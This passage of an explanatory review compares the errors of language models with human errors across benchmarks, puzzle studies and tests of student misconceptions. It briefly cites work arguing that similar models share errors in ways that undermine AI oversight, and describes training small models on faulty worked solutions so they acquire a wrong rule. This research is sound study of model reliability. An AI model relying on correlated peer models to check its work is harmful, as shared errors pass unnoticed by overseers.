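| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's own ratings of difficulty | What light shining through a diamond can do: 37 |
| Transformations | Reformat or edit a text | Longer texts and bigger changes | Extracting the domain from an email address: 39 |

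To put the benchmarks on one scale, the researchers asked people, mostly non-experts, how likely the average person was to fail. They used the answers to convert each measure into a human difficulty from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means people would expect about 35 percent of others to get the question wrong.

Every model became less accurate as questions got harder for people, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition. But no range of difficulty was free of errors. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was almost perfect only in science, up to medium difficulty.

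Suppose a model correctly answers 85 percent of the questions people find easiest and 20 percent of those they find hardest, with a steady decline in between. Its accuracy follows human difficulty almost perfectly, but someone who doesn't check its answers to the easiest questions will accept three wrong ones in every twenty. This correlation could arise even if models and people make mistakes for different reasons. Adding hundred-digit numbers takes more steps than adding two-digit numbers, so both people and models have more chances to make a mistake.

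In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect, no real answer or "unsure". People reliably caught errors only on easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify, so only those questions were safe despite the models' failures. Elsewhere people often accepted wrong answers. They could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject many more answers to those than to easy ones.

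The earliest models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which nobody would mistake for a correct answer. Later models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, gave plausible wrong answers instead, and the rate at which they declined to answer rarely rose as the questions got harder.

### Errors on easy questions

Some apparent errors on easy questions are errors in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks, many of which researchers had retired because models scored so well on them. They gave each question to several models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as one about cows that begins with ten stalls and ends with twenty.

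After the cleaning, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on one set of short arithmetic problems and from 10.1 to 5.2 on a set of longer school problems. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. In one of these questions, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, which date from January 2025 or earlier, failed to work out that "it" was the coffee. The best model, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting, made no errors on ten of the fifteen cleaned benchmarks.

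Some of the remaining errors followed patterns that a human checker would be unlikely to guess. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. It correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 because, it said, there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this error much more often when the right answer had few divisors, and on about 20 percent of problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85 percent of the time, though some models had no trouble with the same kind of question.

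### Humanity's First Exam

The most detailed recent comparison is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Google tested 18 current models on 544 prompts that people should find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original, called the seed, and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. Images accompany 58 percent of the prompts.

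The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. A stricter score measures how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 86 percent on that score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

Four people answered each seed with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or copy and paste. They were right 80 percent of the time on the 315 original seeds. The team kept the seeds that at least three of the four people solved, then removed families with ambiguous prompts, doubtful answers or faulty variants, which left 136. On these questions, which were meant to make models fail, people were right 91 percent of the time and the 18 models averaged about 90 percent on a single attempt.

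People and models had trouble with different kinds of questions. People scored lowest on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76 percent) and on reasoning and language (77 percent), and highest on vision (84 percent). Models scored highest on mathematics (98 percent) and lowest on vision (83 percent). Kelly and colleagues compared 19 narrower categories and found a rank correlation of −0.64, so the categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost never failed at it. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

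The people's errors came mostly from carelessness or false assumptions. A reviewer attributed 244 of their 248 wrong answers to the person rather than the question. Three of the four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Three of the four also named a real treaty when a question asked about an event that never happened.

### What the models got wrong

The team had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, read a sample of the models' wrong answers and assign a cause to each. It attributed 73 percent to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors. Claude classified about 40 percent of the failures as near misses, with a count off by one or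 a single wrong element in a list. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, it chose the same cause 84 percent of the time but classified only 32 percent of the failures as near misses.

In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle in which the team had changed a key condition. The 132 errors in carrying out simple text procedures came almost entirely from the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

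Anthropic's models hedged, by expressing doubt or offering alternatives, in 39 percent of their failures, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The team didn't count hedging in correct answers, so it's unclear whether hedging by any of these models is a useful warning that an answer is wrong.

The models' strength in mathematics depends partly on how much reasoning they write out before answering. At a low setting, where it reported no reasoning tokens, Gemini 4 Argon got all sixteen answers right in 48 percent of the mathematics families and 67 percent of the vision families, so it did better on vision, as people do. At its high setting, it reached 87 percent in mathematics and stayed at 67 percent in vision. Several other models changed in the same way, though Gemini 4 Neon was better at mathematics than vision at both settings. Someone who checks a model's answers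 may therefore have to relearn where it tends to fail after changing its reasoning setting.

### Difficulty within a category

People's success on a question didn't predict the models' success. Models were right on 89 percent of the seeds that all four people solved, and on 93 percent of those that three solved. Models did worse on the seeds that all four people solved in each of three categories (vision, spatial questions and reasoning), so the difference isn't just a result of mixing categories. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 seeds that all four people solved.

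This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four people are too few to rank questions this similar. Suppose each person had the same 87 percent chance of solving any of the seeds. By luck alone, all four would solve about 63 percent of the seeds that at least three solved. The actual share was 86 of 136, also 63 percent. The questions that one person missed may have been no harder than the rest, in which case there were no differences in human difficulty for the models' results to match.

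The results within families of similar prompts are more informative. A child who can't borrow in subtraction will fail nearly every problem that needs borrowing. If the models had gaps like this, a model that failed one prompt in a family would usually fail the others too. Gemini 4 Carbon got 93.8 percent of individual prompts right four times out of four. If its failures within a family were unrelated, it would get all four prompts in a family right 0.938⁴ = 77.4 percent of the time. The actual figure was 80.5 percent, so failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its close variants.

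The other leading models were similar. In 61 to 85 percent of the families where one of the top twelve models failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on every attempt. The models clearly had the skill those families test, but something about a particular picture or sentence made them fail.

### How the choice of questions affects the comparison

Kelly and colleagues admitted a seed question to the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions that sound simple and failures that seem absurd. This is a sensible way to find models' weak spots but a poor way to compare which questions are hard for people and for models, because the selection can produce opposite difficulty rankings among the chosen questions even if the rankings aren't opposite for questions in general.

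Suppose people are equally good at counting and arithmetic. They get 98 percent of the simplest questions right, at level 1, and lose two percentage points with each further level. A model is reliable up to level 3 in counting and level 8 in arithmetic. An author who needs questions that the model fails can use level 4 for counting but needs level 9 for arithmetic. People will get 92 percent of those counting questions right and 82 percent of the arithmetic questions, so they will look worse at arithmetic because the author had to make those questions harder.

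Suppose a newer model masters arithmetic at level 9 but still miscounts. On this test, people are worse at arithmetic and the model is worse at counting, so their rankings are reversed, even though higher levels of each skill are harder for both people and models. On a random sample of questions, people would have done equally well at both skills. Something like this may have happened with the sentence full of capital letters, which looks like a question that an author kept lengthening until a model got it wrong.

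Selection can also hide a real correlation. Suppose people find 800 of 1,000 questions easy and 200 hard, and a model fails 5 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. Human difficulty is a good guide to where this model fails. But if a test includes only the 120 questions the model failed, 40 easy and 80 hard, it scores zero on both kinds and the relationship disappears. The exam's filter was much looser, since one error in twenty attempts was enough to keep a question, but it works in the same direction. Later removing the questions that fewer than three people solved weakens the relationship further, because it leaves out most of the range of human difficulty.

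A second problem with the −0.64 is that the human figures come from all 315 original seeds, while the models' figures come from the 136 that survived. The five models that the team used to select the seeds show the same order of categories on all 315, so the difference between the two sets probably doesn't explain the reversal. Selection could still have affected the result, though, because those five models' failures decided which questions got in. Most of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, which makes their weakness in vision more convincing than the exact correlation.

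Zhou and colleagues found that models make more errors on questions that are harder for people, using questions that weren't chosen by whether models failed them. Their models were older and worked only with text, but the two results could both be right even for the same model. Within one kind of task, more steps or more obscure facts make a question harder for almost any solver, but people and models can have quite different strengths across kinds of task. Difficulty doesn't always match even within one kind of task, since the abstract grid puzzles that are hard for people only weakly match those that are hard for models.

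The exam shows that current models fail on many questions that most people answer correctly in about a minute, especially questions about images. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. To measure that, somebody would have to give models and people the same questions, drawn at random from real work.

### Errors that models share

Models often fail on the same questions as other models. In one family of spatial questions from the exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. All the other prompts in that family produced 11 wrong answers in total. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for an average of 61 percent of the failures, compared with the 43 percent expected if each model had failed on a random prompt.

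Different language models tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

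A small medical study found the same tendency in newer models. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models from different companies on 100 multiple-choice questions, each in both English and Turkish. The 1,000 answers included only 23 errors, on 12 questions. Models missed five of those questions more than once, and on each of the five, every wrong answer was the same option.

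One of the two questions with five errors asked for the smallest human chromosome. Five of the ten answers were chromosome 22. The numbering suggests this and textbooks used to teach it, but chromosome 21 is smaller. The other question asked for the probability that a woman carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The probability starts at 1/2 because her mother is a carrier, and the woman's own three healthy sons lower it to 1/9. All five wrong answers to this question were also the same.

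Three of these five questions had only two errors each, which could have come from one model answering in both languages. But five errors on one question must involve at least three models. The study didn't compare the models with people, many of whom would probably also answer chromosome 22. Several models may share an error because it is a common human mistake that they all learned from the same kind of text.

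Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They extended error consistency, the measure of whether two solvers are right and wrong on the same items, so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Their version also uses the probabilities that a model gives to each option. If each model simply picks one option, and every question has m options, the agreement to expect by chance becomes

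p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. Take two models that each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and suppose they are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. Error consistency is 0.38 whatever wrong answers they give. On the new measure, they score 0.37 if they choose the same wrong option on 8 of those 10 questions, but only 0.22 if they do so on 3.

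Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Agreement was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of the errors that models share. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues checked 270 school mathematics questions from MMLU, the collection used in both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, and had to discard only two. In a set of short arithmetic problems, Vendrow and colleagues discarded 27 out of 300.

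Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. That is about 2.5 times as many as one would expect from the correlations between pairs of models, though the ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems.

Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on 12.7 percent. With 67 models and four options, at least one model will nearly always pick the right letter by luck.

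Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true. They worked out how often two models accept the same false claim from how often each accepts false claims, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

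If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces this to 8.2 percent, and with uncorrelated errors it would be 4 percent.

The actual results were similar. When the researchers estimated each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the internal activity, the shared-error rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs than for same-family pairs.

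People share mistakes too, so none of this means that models' errors overlap more than people's do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare the two directly. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and the most common label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

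Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. People had 5.8 on the same material. On two other sets of sentences, the models had 2.4 and 2.5, and people had 4.8 and 4.0.

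How much the hundred people disagreed on a question, used as a measure of its difficulty for humans, explained little of the overlap in the models' errors. The models also all tended to label sentences as contradictions where most people saw none, which accounted for about half of the labels they gave when all nine were wrong. However, this comparison favours people, because the majority of them decided what counted as an error. A model that interprets a sentence in a defensible but less popular way is marked wrong, as is every other model that learned the same interpretation.

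## Do models give the wrong answers that learners give?

A model and a learner may get the same question wrong but give different answers. If models tend to give the same wrong answers as learners, such as 25 for 52 − 37, knowing learners' common mistakes helps people check a model's work.

Multiple-choice tests are convenient for this comparison because each question has only a few wrong answers and schools can record how many students choose each one. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 questions along with students' answers. They compared the share of students who chose each wrong option with the probability that language models gave it. This comparison is possible even when the model answers correctly. Suppose 60 percent of students choose the right option, and 25, 10 and 5 percent choose the three wrong ones. A model that gives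 the right option a probability of 0.90 and the wrong ones 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 will nearly always answer correctly, but it ranks the wrong options in the same order as the students.

Liu and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the models' probabilities and the students' choices. When a model answered wrongly, it tended to choose the students' most common wrong answer, whether the model was small or large.

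The multiple-choice format could produce some of this agreement. Test writers design wrong options to catch mistakes they have seen students make, and a student or model that gets the question wrong has to pick one of them. If one wrong option is tempting and the other two are absurd, the wrong answer will almost always be the tempting one, whatever caused the mistake. Published questions may also appear in a model's training text, sometimes with a discussion of the usual wrong answer.

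Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided the second problem by using 21 physics questions about relative motion, many with drawings, that nobody had put online. They gave each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all leading models at the end of 2025. The models averaged 73, 89 and 97 percent, compared with 62 percent for 267 first-year physics students in Trento.

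The models mostly chose different wrong answers from the students. In 20 cases, a model got a question wrong at least once. In 7 of these, its most common wrong option was also the students' most common one, which is about what we would expect by chance with three wrong options per question. In all 8 cases where a model got a question wrong more than half the time, it favoured a different wrong option from the students.

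In one question, Alice passes under a bridge on a boat while a drone flies straight across the river. The drone moves faster relative to Alice than relative to the bridge, because the boat's motion adds a sideways component. About 84 percent of the students got this right. In all 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 answered that nobody could tell without knowing the two speeds. It had misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly along the river, and its physics was correct for that situation. When the researchers let it reason for longer, it stopped making most of its physics errors but still got this question wrong.

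Tufino and colleagues also found that each model concentrated its errors on a single wrong option, while the students' errors were more spread out. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the 30 attempts came from one model and the student answers came from 267 people. One student who answered the same question 30 times would probably repeat herself too. Misread drawings caused most of the models' errors, so the test provides little evidence about whether models share students' misconceptions about physics when questions contain only text.

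### Errors on request

Much of the evidence that models can make students' mistakes comes from models told to make them. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested the same models with and without such an instruction. The test had 60 questions about what a short Python program will print, two for each of 30 known misconceptions. In one program, the first condition checks that a list isn't empty and the second checks whether its first item is 1. Python skips the second check if the first one fails. A beginner who thinks Python always runs both checks expects the program to crash on an empty list.

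All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 60 questions correctly without special instructions. When Yeltekin told them to answer like someone with the misconception, they gave the beginner's answer to between 85 and 97 percent of the questions. Half of the questions were true-or-false, where any wrong answer counts as the beginner's, which made high scores easier to get. Still, the models could produce errors they didn't otherwise make.

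Some smaller models had trouble following the instruction to answer incorrectly. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained for programming gave the correct answer 53 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the general version of the same size. In its written reasoning, the programming version started with the misconception and then switched to solving the problem.

Models can imitate students' errors well enough to convince experts. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write Java programs that run but contain exactly one logic error of the kind a student might make. They had about 74,000 distinct programs by real students for comparison. Two annotators looked at a mixture of real programs and programs by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, without knowing which were which. They judged 164 of the 196 generated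 programs (84 percent) to be student work. This result would mean more if the study also reported what share of the real programs they judged to be student work.

The annotators even rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students', at 4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale, apparently because the model's errors were tidier. Almost half of the model's errors were faulty conditions, compared with a quarter of the students'. A leftover category, which included wrong approaches and programs with several errors, contained 28 percent of the students' programs and 7 percent of the model's. Keramati and colleagues call the model an "idealized novice". The model was told to include exactly one error, which must explain some of this tidiness.

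Models that play students are better at predicting whether a question will be hard than at predicting how students will get it wrong. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated students helped estimate how many real students would fail a mathematics question, but their most common wrong answer seldom matched the real students'. Models in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) had moderate success at identifying the wrong option students choose most often, but most did no better than chance at identifying the one students choose least often.

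Developers can also train a misconception into a model. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) taught three small models to solve linear equations, then trained them further on worked solutions that contained a single wrong rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that 2(3x + 4) becomes 6x + 4 instead of 6x + 8. The models learned the rule but also began to fail equations to which it didn't apply. A child with a subtraction bug, by contrast, can still do the problems that don't need borrowing. Adding correct solutions to the training data, in some cases only a quarter as many as the faulty ones, largely fixed this problem. Models that learned ten misconceptions at once didn't have it, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93 to 98 percent.

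The models needed training examples that showed the wrong steps. When the examples contained only the wrong final answers, the models reproduced the misconception less than 30 percent of the time, even after 1,600 examples. This complicates the idea that models pick up people's misconceptions from text. They may easily learn a false statement that appears on thousands of web pages, but a wrong procedure seems harder to learn from pages that show only its results. The experiment used small models and a late stage of training, so we can't tell from it what happens when a large model is trained on most of the internet.

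### Working back from a wrong answer to a rule

Multiple-choice tests limit every solver to the errors that the test's author thought of. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) had solvers construct their answers from scratch in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, the largest comparison so far of the form of people's and models' errors. The puzzles came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and were the kind of coloured-grid puzzle that Beger and colleagues gave to models. Solvers had to work out a rule from a few pairs of example grids, then fill in a new grid one cell at a time. The human answers came from more than 1,700 people, who had up to three attempts at each puzzle.

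The method resembles the one Brown and colleagues used for children's subtraction, but Brown's group had to think up the faulty procedures themselves, whereas LeGris and colleagues had a language model propose them.

In one puzzle, the answer is a larger grid made of four copies of the original. Going clockwise from the top left, each copy is turned a further 90 degrees clockwise. If the original has colours A and B in its top row and C and D in its bottom row, the correct answer is in the first column below. The other columns show two of the most common kinds of wrong answer.

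| Correct answer | Four plain copies | Reflections instead of rotations |
|---|---|---|
| A B C A | A B A B | A B B A |
| C D D B | C D C D | C D D C |
| B D D C | A B A B | C D D C |
| A C B A | C D C D | A B B A |

A correct program for this puzzle needs six lines:

1. quarter = the original turned 90 degrees
2. half = the original turned 180 degrees
3. three-quarter = the original turned 270 degrees
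4. top = the original beside quarter
5. bottom = three-quarter beside half
6. answer = top above bottom

Suppose somebody drew four plain copies. A language model receives the puzzle, the correct program and this wrong answer, and proposes new versions of a few lines. Changing line 4 to "top = the original beside the original" and line 6 to "answer = top above top" is enough to produce the wrong answer.

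Next, ordinary software makes the changes and deletes every line that no longer affects the answer, here lines 1, 2, 3 and 5, which leaves a two-line program. The software then runs this program on the test grid and keeps it only if the result matches the person's answer, allowing up to two differing cells on grids of ten or more cells. Finally, the software runs a program it keeps on the puzzle's example grids to check whether the wrong rule fits any of the examples the person saw. For each wrong answer, the language model makes fifteen proposals: five that change at most two lines, five that change at most four, and five that change at most eight.

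The language model only has to guess at programs, because the method discards any that don't reproduce the person's wrong answer. But a program that does may not match the rule the person followed. For each wrong answer it could reproduce, the method found a median of two different programs. The teachers who played BUGGY had the same difficulty when two different rules fitted all the answers they had seen.

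LeGris and colleagues tested the method on 148 errors they had planted, so they knew the cause of each. When they allowed three changed lines, the method found a matching program for all but one error. It assigned the right error type to 76 percent. Much of the inaccuracy came from the language model that labelled the errors, which was right about only 85 percent even when it saw the planted programs. The rest arose mostly because different programs can produce the same grid.

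### What people and models got wrong

The method reproduced 49 percent of the 7,402 wrong human answers in the analysis. For comparison, LeGris and colleagues gave 400 of the puzzles, ten times each, to two reasoning models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

| | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | GPT-OSS-120B, low effort |
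|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per attempt | 59.9% | 80.6% | 72.3% | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| Wrong answers that an edited program reproduced | 52.5% | 51.5% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| Extra shortening of the program, in percentage points | 13.9 | 11.9 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Reproduced errors that came from choosing the wrong feature | 45.2% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 49.1% | 42.6% |

The people's column covers the same 400 puzzles. In the last two rows, the models' figures cover only the 56 puzzles where people and both models, at every setting, made errors that the method could reproduce, so small differences from the people's figures don't mean much.

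The third row shows how much simpler the wrong rules were than the right ones. The editing can shorten a program but can't lengthen it, so some shortening would happen even if people didn't simplify anything. To allow for this, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, where the programs became 5.2 percent shorter. The programs for people's wrong answers became 19.1 percent shorter, and the difference is the 13.9 points in the table. Every model also tended to simplify, and GPT-OSS did so more when it was allowed less reasoning.

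The most common error in both people and models was choosing the wrong feature. In one puzzle, all the shapes should turn blue except the odd one out, which should turn red. The most frequent wrong answer made the rightmost shape red. That rule works on the first two examples, where the odd shape happens to be on the right, but fails on the third. About 21 percent of people's reproduced errors came from rules that worked on some of the examples but not all. Another 1.7 percent came from rules that fitted every example and were arguably as good as the official one.

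Human and model errors were similar enough that software had trouble telling them apart. LeGris and colleagues trained three classifiers to distinguish the two, based on which operations the edited program had gained or lost. A classifier's score is the chance that, given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, it ranks the model's error as more machine-like. Guessing gives 0.5, and the classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69. On errors from the two model settings that solved more puzzles than people do, scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

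These classifiers only counted operations, so a better one might do better. The counts still differed somewhat between people and models. About 5 percent of the human errors involved an extra arithmetic step, compared with 10 to 16 percent of the models' errors. People more often left out a drawing or colouring step, in about 12 percent of their errors compared with 2 to 9 percent of the models'.

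People and models mostly failed on different puzzles, though. The rank correlation between people's success rate on each puzzle and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the models' success rates correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. Someone who knows which wrong rules people tend to adopt may recognise a model's error, but can't reliably tell from how hard people find a puzzle whether a model will get it wrong.

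### What the puzzle study leaves out

LeGris and colleagues wanted to study wrong rules, so they removed answers that probably had another cause. They dropped blank grids, copies of the test grid or of an example, and answers on larger grids with at most two wrong cells, which were often plausible mis-clicks. Together these made up 15.6 percent of the distinct wrong answers. In psychologists' terms, the study compares mistakes and leaves out most of the likely slips, so it doesn't show whether models make slips like people's.

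The method also failed to reproduce about half of the remaining errors. Since an edit can replace a line but never add one, the method will miss many answers that follow from a rule more complicated than the right one. The finding that people and models both simplify therefore applies only to errors the method can detect. If people and models differ most in their elaborate or chaotic errors, the study would understate the difference. A program also cannot distinguish a model that adopted a wrong rule from one that knew the right rule but failed to apply it, as in the Potemkin studies.

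The participants were adults recruited online, and the study didn't compare inexperienced solvers with practised ones. "Novice" describes these participants only loosely, because anyone facing a new puzzle has to discover its rule. A child who was never taught to borrow in subtraction lacks knowledge that other people have, whereas these participants had all the information they needed on the screen.

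Finally, two open-weight models are a small sample, and neither is among today's strongest. The best current models solve nearly all of these puzzles, so they would leave few errors to analyse. It's unclear whether those errors would be more or less like human ones.

### Everyday reasoning

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the study in which changing one word could make people and models more or less accurate, found a closer resemblance. It gave 142 people and 46 models short stories with a missing word and two options to choose from. Each question had only one wrong option, so any two solvers who failed the same question gave the same wrong answer.

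In one story, some coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. People chose "colder", the intended answer, 79 percent of the time. When the story used stew instead of coffee, they chose it less than 1 percent of the time. People averaged 71 percent accuracy on the main set of stories. Google's small gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled them most, averaged 61 percent. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* sorted the stories into 22 groups by topic and format, and the groups that were hard for people were also hard for this model, with a correlation of 0.89.

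The researchers asked a second group of 70 people some questions twice, including the ones they had got wrong. Getting a question wrong the first time raised the odds of getting it wrong again almost fourfold, and participants even justified their wrong answers. This suggests that people were making mistakes, not just careless slips. Some of these mistakes may be sensible guesses about what the storyteller meant, since people seldom mention irrelevant details, such as a stove that has nothing to do with the stew.

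In the stories, more accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90 and 87 percent of the questions right and avoided many errors that people made. The grid puzzles showed the reverse, with the errors of more accurate models being harder to tell from human ones. But the two studies measure different things. In the stories, a model that solves a question people fail counts as less like them, while LeGris and colleagues compared only wrong answers.

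### Plurals of invented words

A test of invented words separates two kinds of human error. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of made-up words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Each language had 40 speakers and 30 words. The models included ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Grok 3, all now old. The design comes from a classic test in which children hear about one "wug" and say what two are called.

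People and models sometimes made the same wrong plurals. Both turned "sungus" into "sungi" instead of the expected "sunguses", presumably on the pattern of "cactus" and "cacti". "Sungi" may not be an error, since no dictionary lists the word. Both also wrote "lutys" instead of "luties". In Catalan, both often missed a spelling change and turned "fronja" into "fronjes" instead of "fronges". In each case, they applied a real pattern of the language in the wrong place.

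Only people made typing errors or added stray words such as "yes". Some people also replaced an invented word with the real one it resembled, such as "computer" for "fomputer", which looks like a capture error. So the models shared people's mistakes about grammar but not their slips, as one might expect of programs trained on edited text. The models copied almost perfectly in this test, but they might still make slips in longer or less familiar tasks.

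BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words, made errors that were nothing like a person's. It got almost everything wrong and gave unrelated words such as "tree" or "child". The other five models performed about as well as people overall, so including BERT in the average would make models look much worse than people at this task.

### Do similar answers have a similar cause?

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* has the most direct evidence about causes, because its researchers altered the models. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. Some heads mattered most when the relation in a story changed, for example from "north of" to "south of", which should change the answer. Others mattered most when an irrelevant detail changed, such as a painting becoming a mountain. When the researchers switched off the heads that responded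 to irrelevant details, gemma-4-12b's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to relations had a smaller effect than switching off heads at random.

This is good evidence that the model errs like people because it is sensitive to particular words, rather than because it follows a garbled but general rule. However, switching off the detail heads also reduced the model's accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance could come from general damage to the model. Nobody can switch off parts of a person's brain to test whether the same explanation holds for people. The researchers argue that people also match patterns, because human errors are consistent and depend on details in similar ways. That inference is reasonable, but it is based only on behaviour.

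For the grid puzzles, LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models stop searching once they have a rule that seems good enough. The experiment that varied reasoning effort supports this for GPT-OSS, whose wrong rules were simplest at the lowest effort. They didn't run the corresponding experiment on people, which would vary how much time they have.

People and models may also stop checking examples in different ways. When a person's wrong rule fitted only some of the examples, it fitted the first ones on the screen in 41 percent of cases and the last ones in 17 percent, as would happen if people worked through the examples in order and stopped early. GPT-OSS's wrong rules also fitted the first examples more often at high effort, but at medium effort they fitted the last ones more often, and Qwen's showed no consistent pattern. However, puzzle authors may put simple examples first,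 in which case an oversimplified rule would fit those examples even if people had looked at all of them.

The results with invented words suggest that similar errors have different causes. People did worst in English, possibly because some of the made-up English words resembled words with irregular plurals. The models did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages and probably the least training text, a disadvantage that native speakers of Catalan don't share. Pantelidou and colleagues found that the number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than grammatical complexity did, though this result is rough because it covers only four languages.

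A question from the physics test shows that a model can give the same wrong answer as students for a different reason. The English translation used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, for an Italian phrase that means "attached to the body". GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in 97 percent of its attempts, while 87 percent of the students got it right. After Tufino and colleagues replaced the word with "attached", the model still got it wrong 20 percent of the time, and all its wrong answers were the students' most common wrong option. Its explanations showed that it was still reading the question in a specialist sense, which a first-year student reading it in Italian would be unlikely to do.

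## Experiments on slips and memory lapses

Most of the wrong answers discussed so far were mistakes, in which the solver followed a wrong rule or misread the question. Slips and lapses, in which the solver knows the right answer or has just seen it but still gets it wrong, need different experiments. Psychologists have many tests of this kind for people, and several research groups have now given them to language models.

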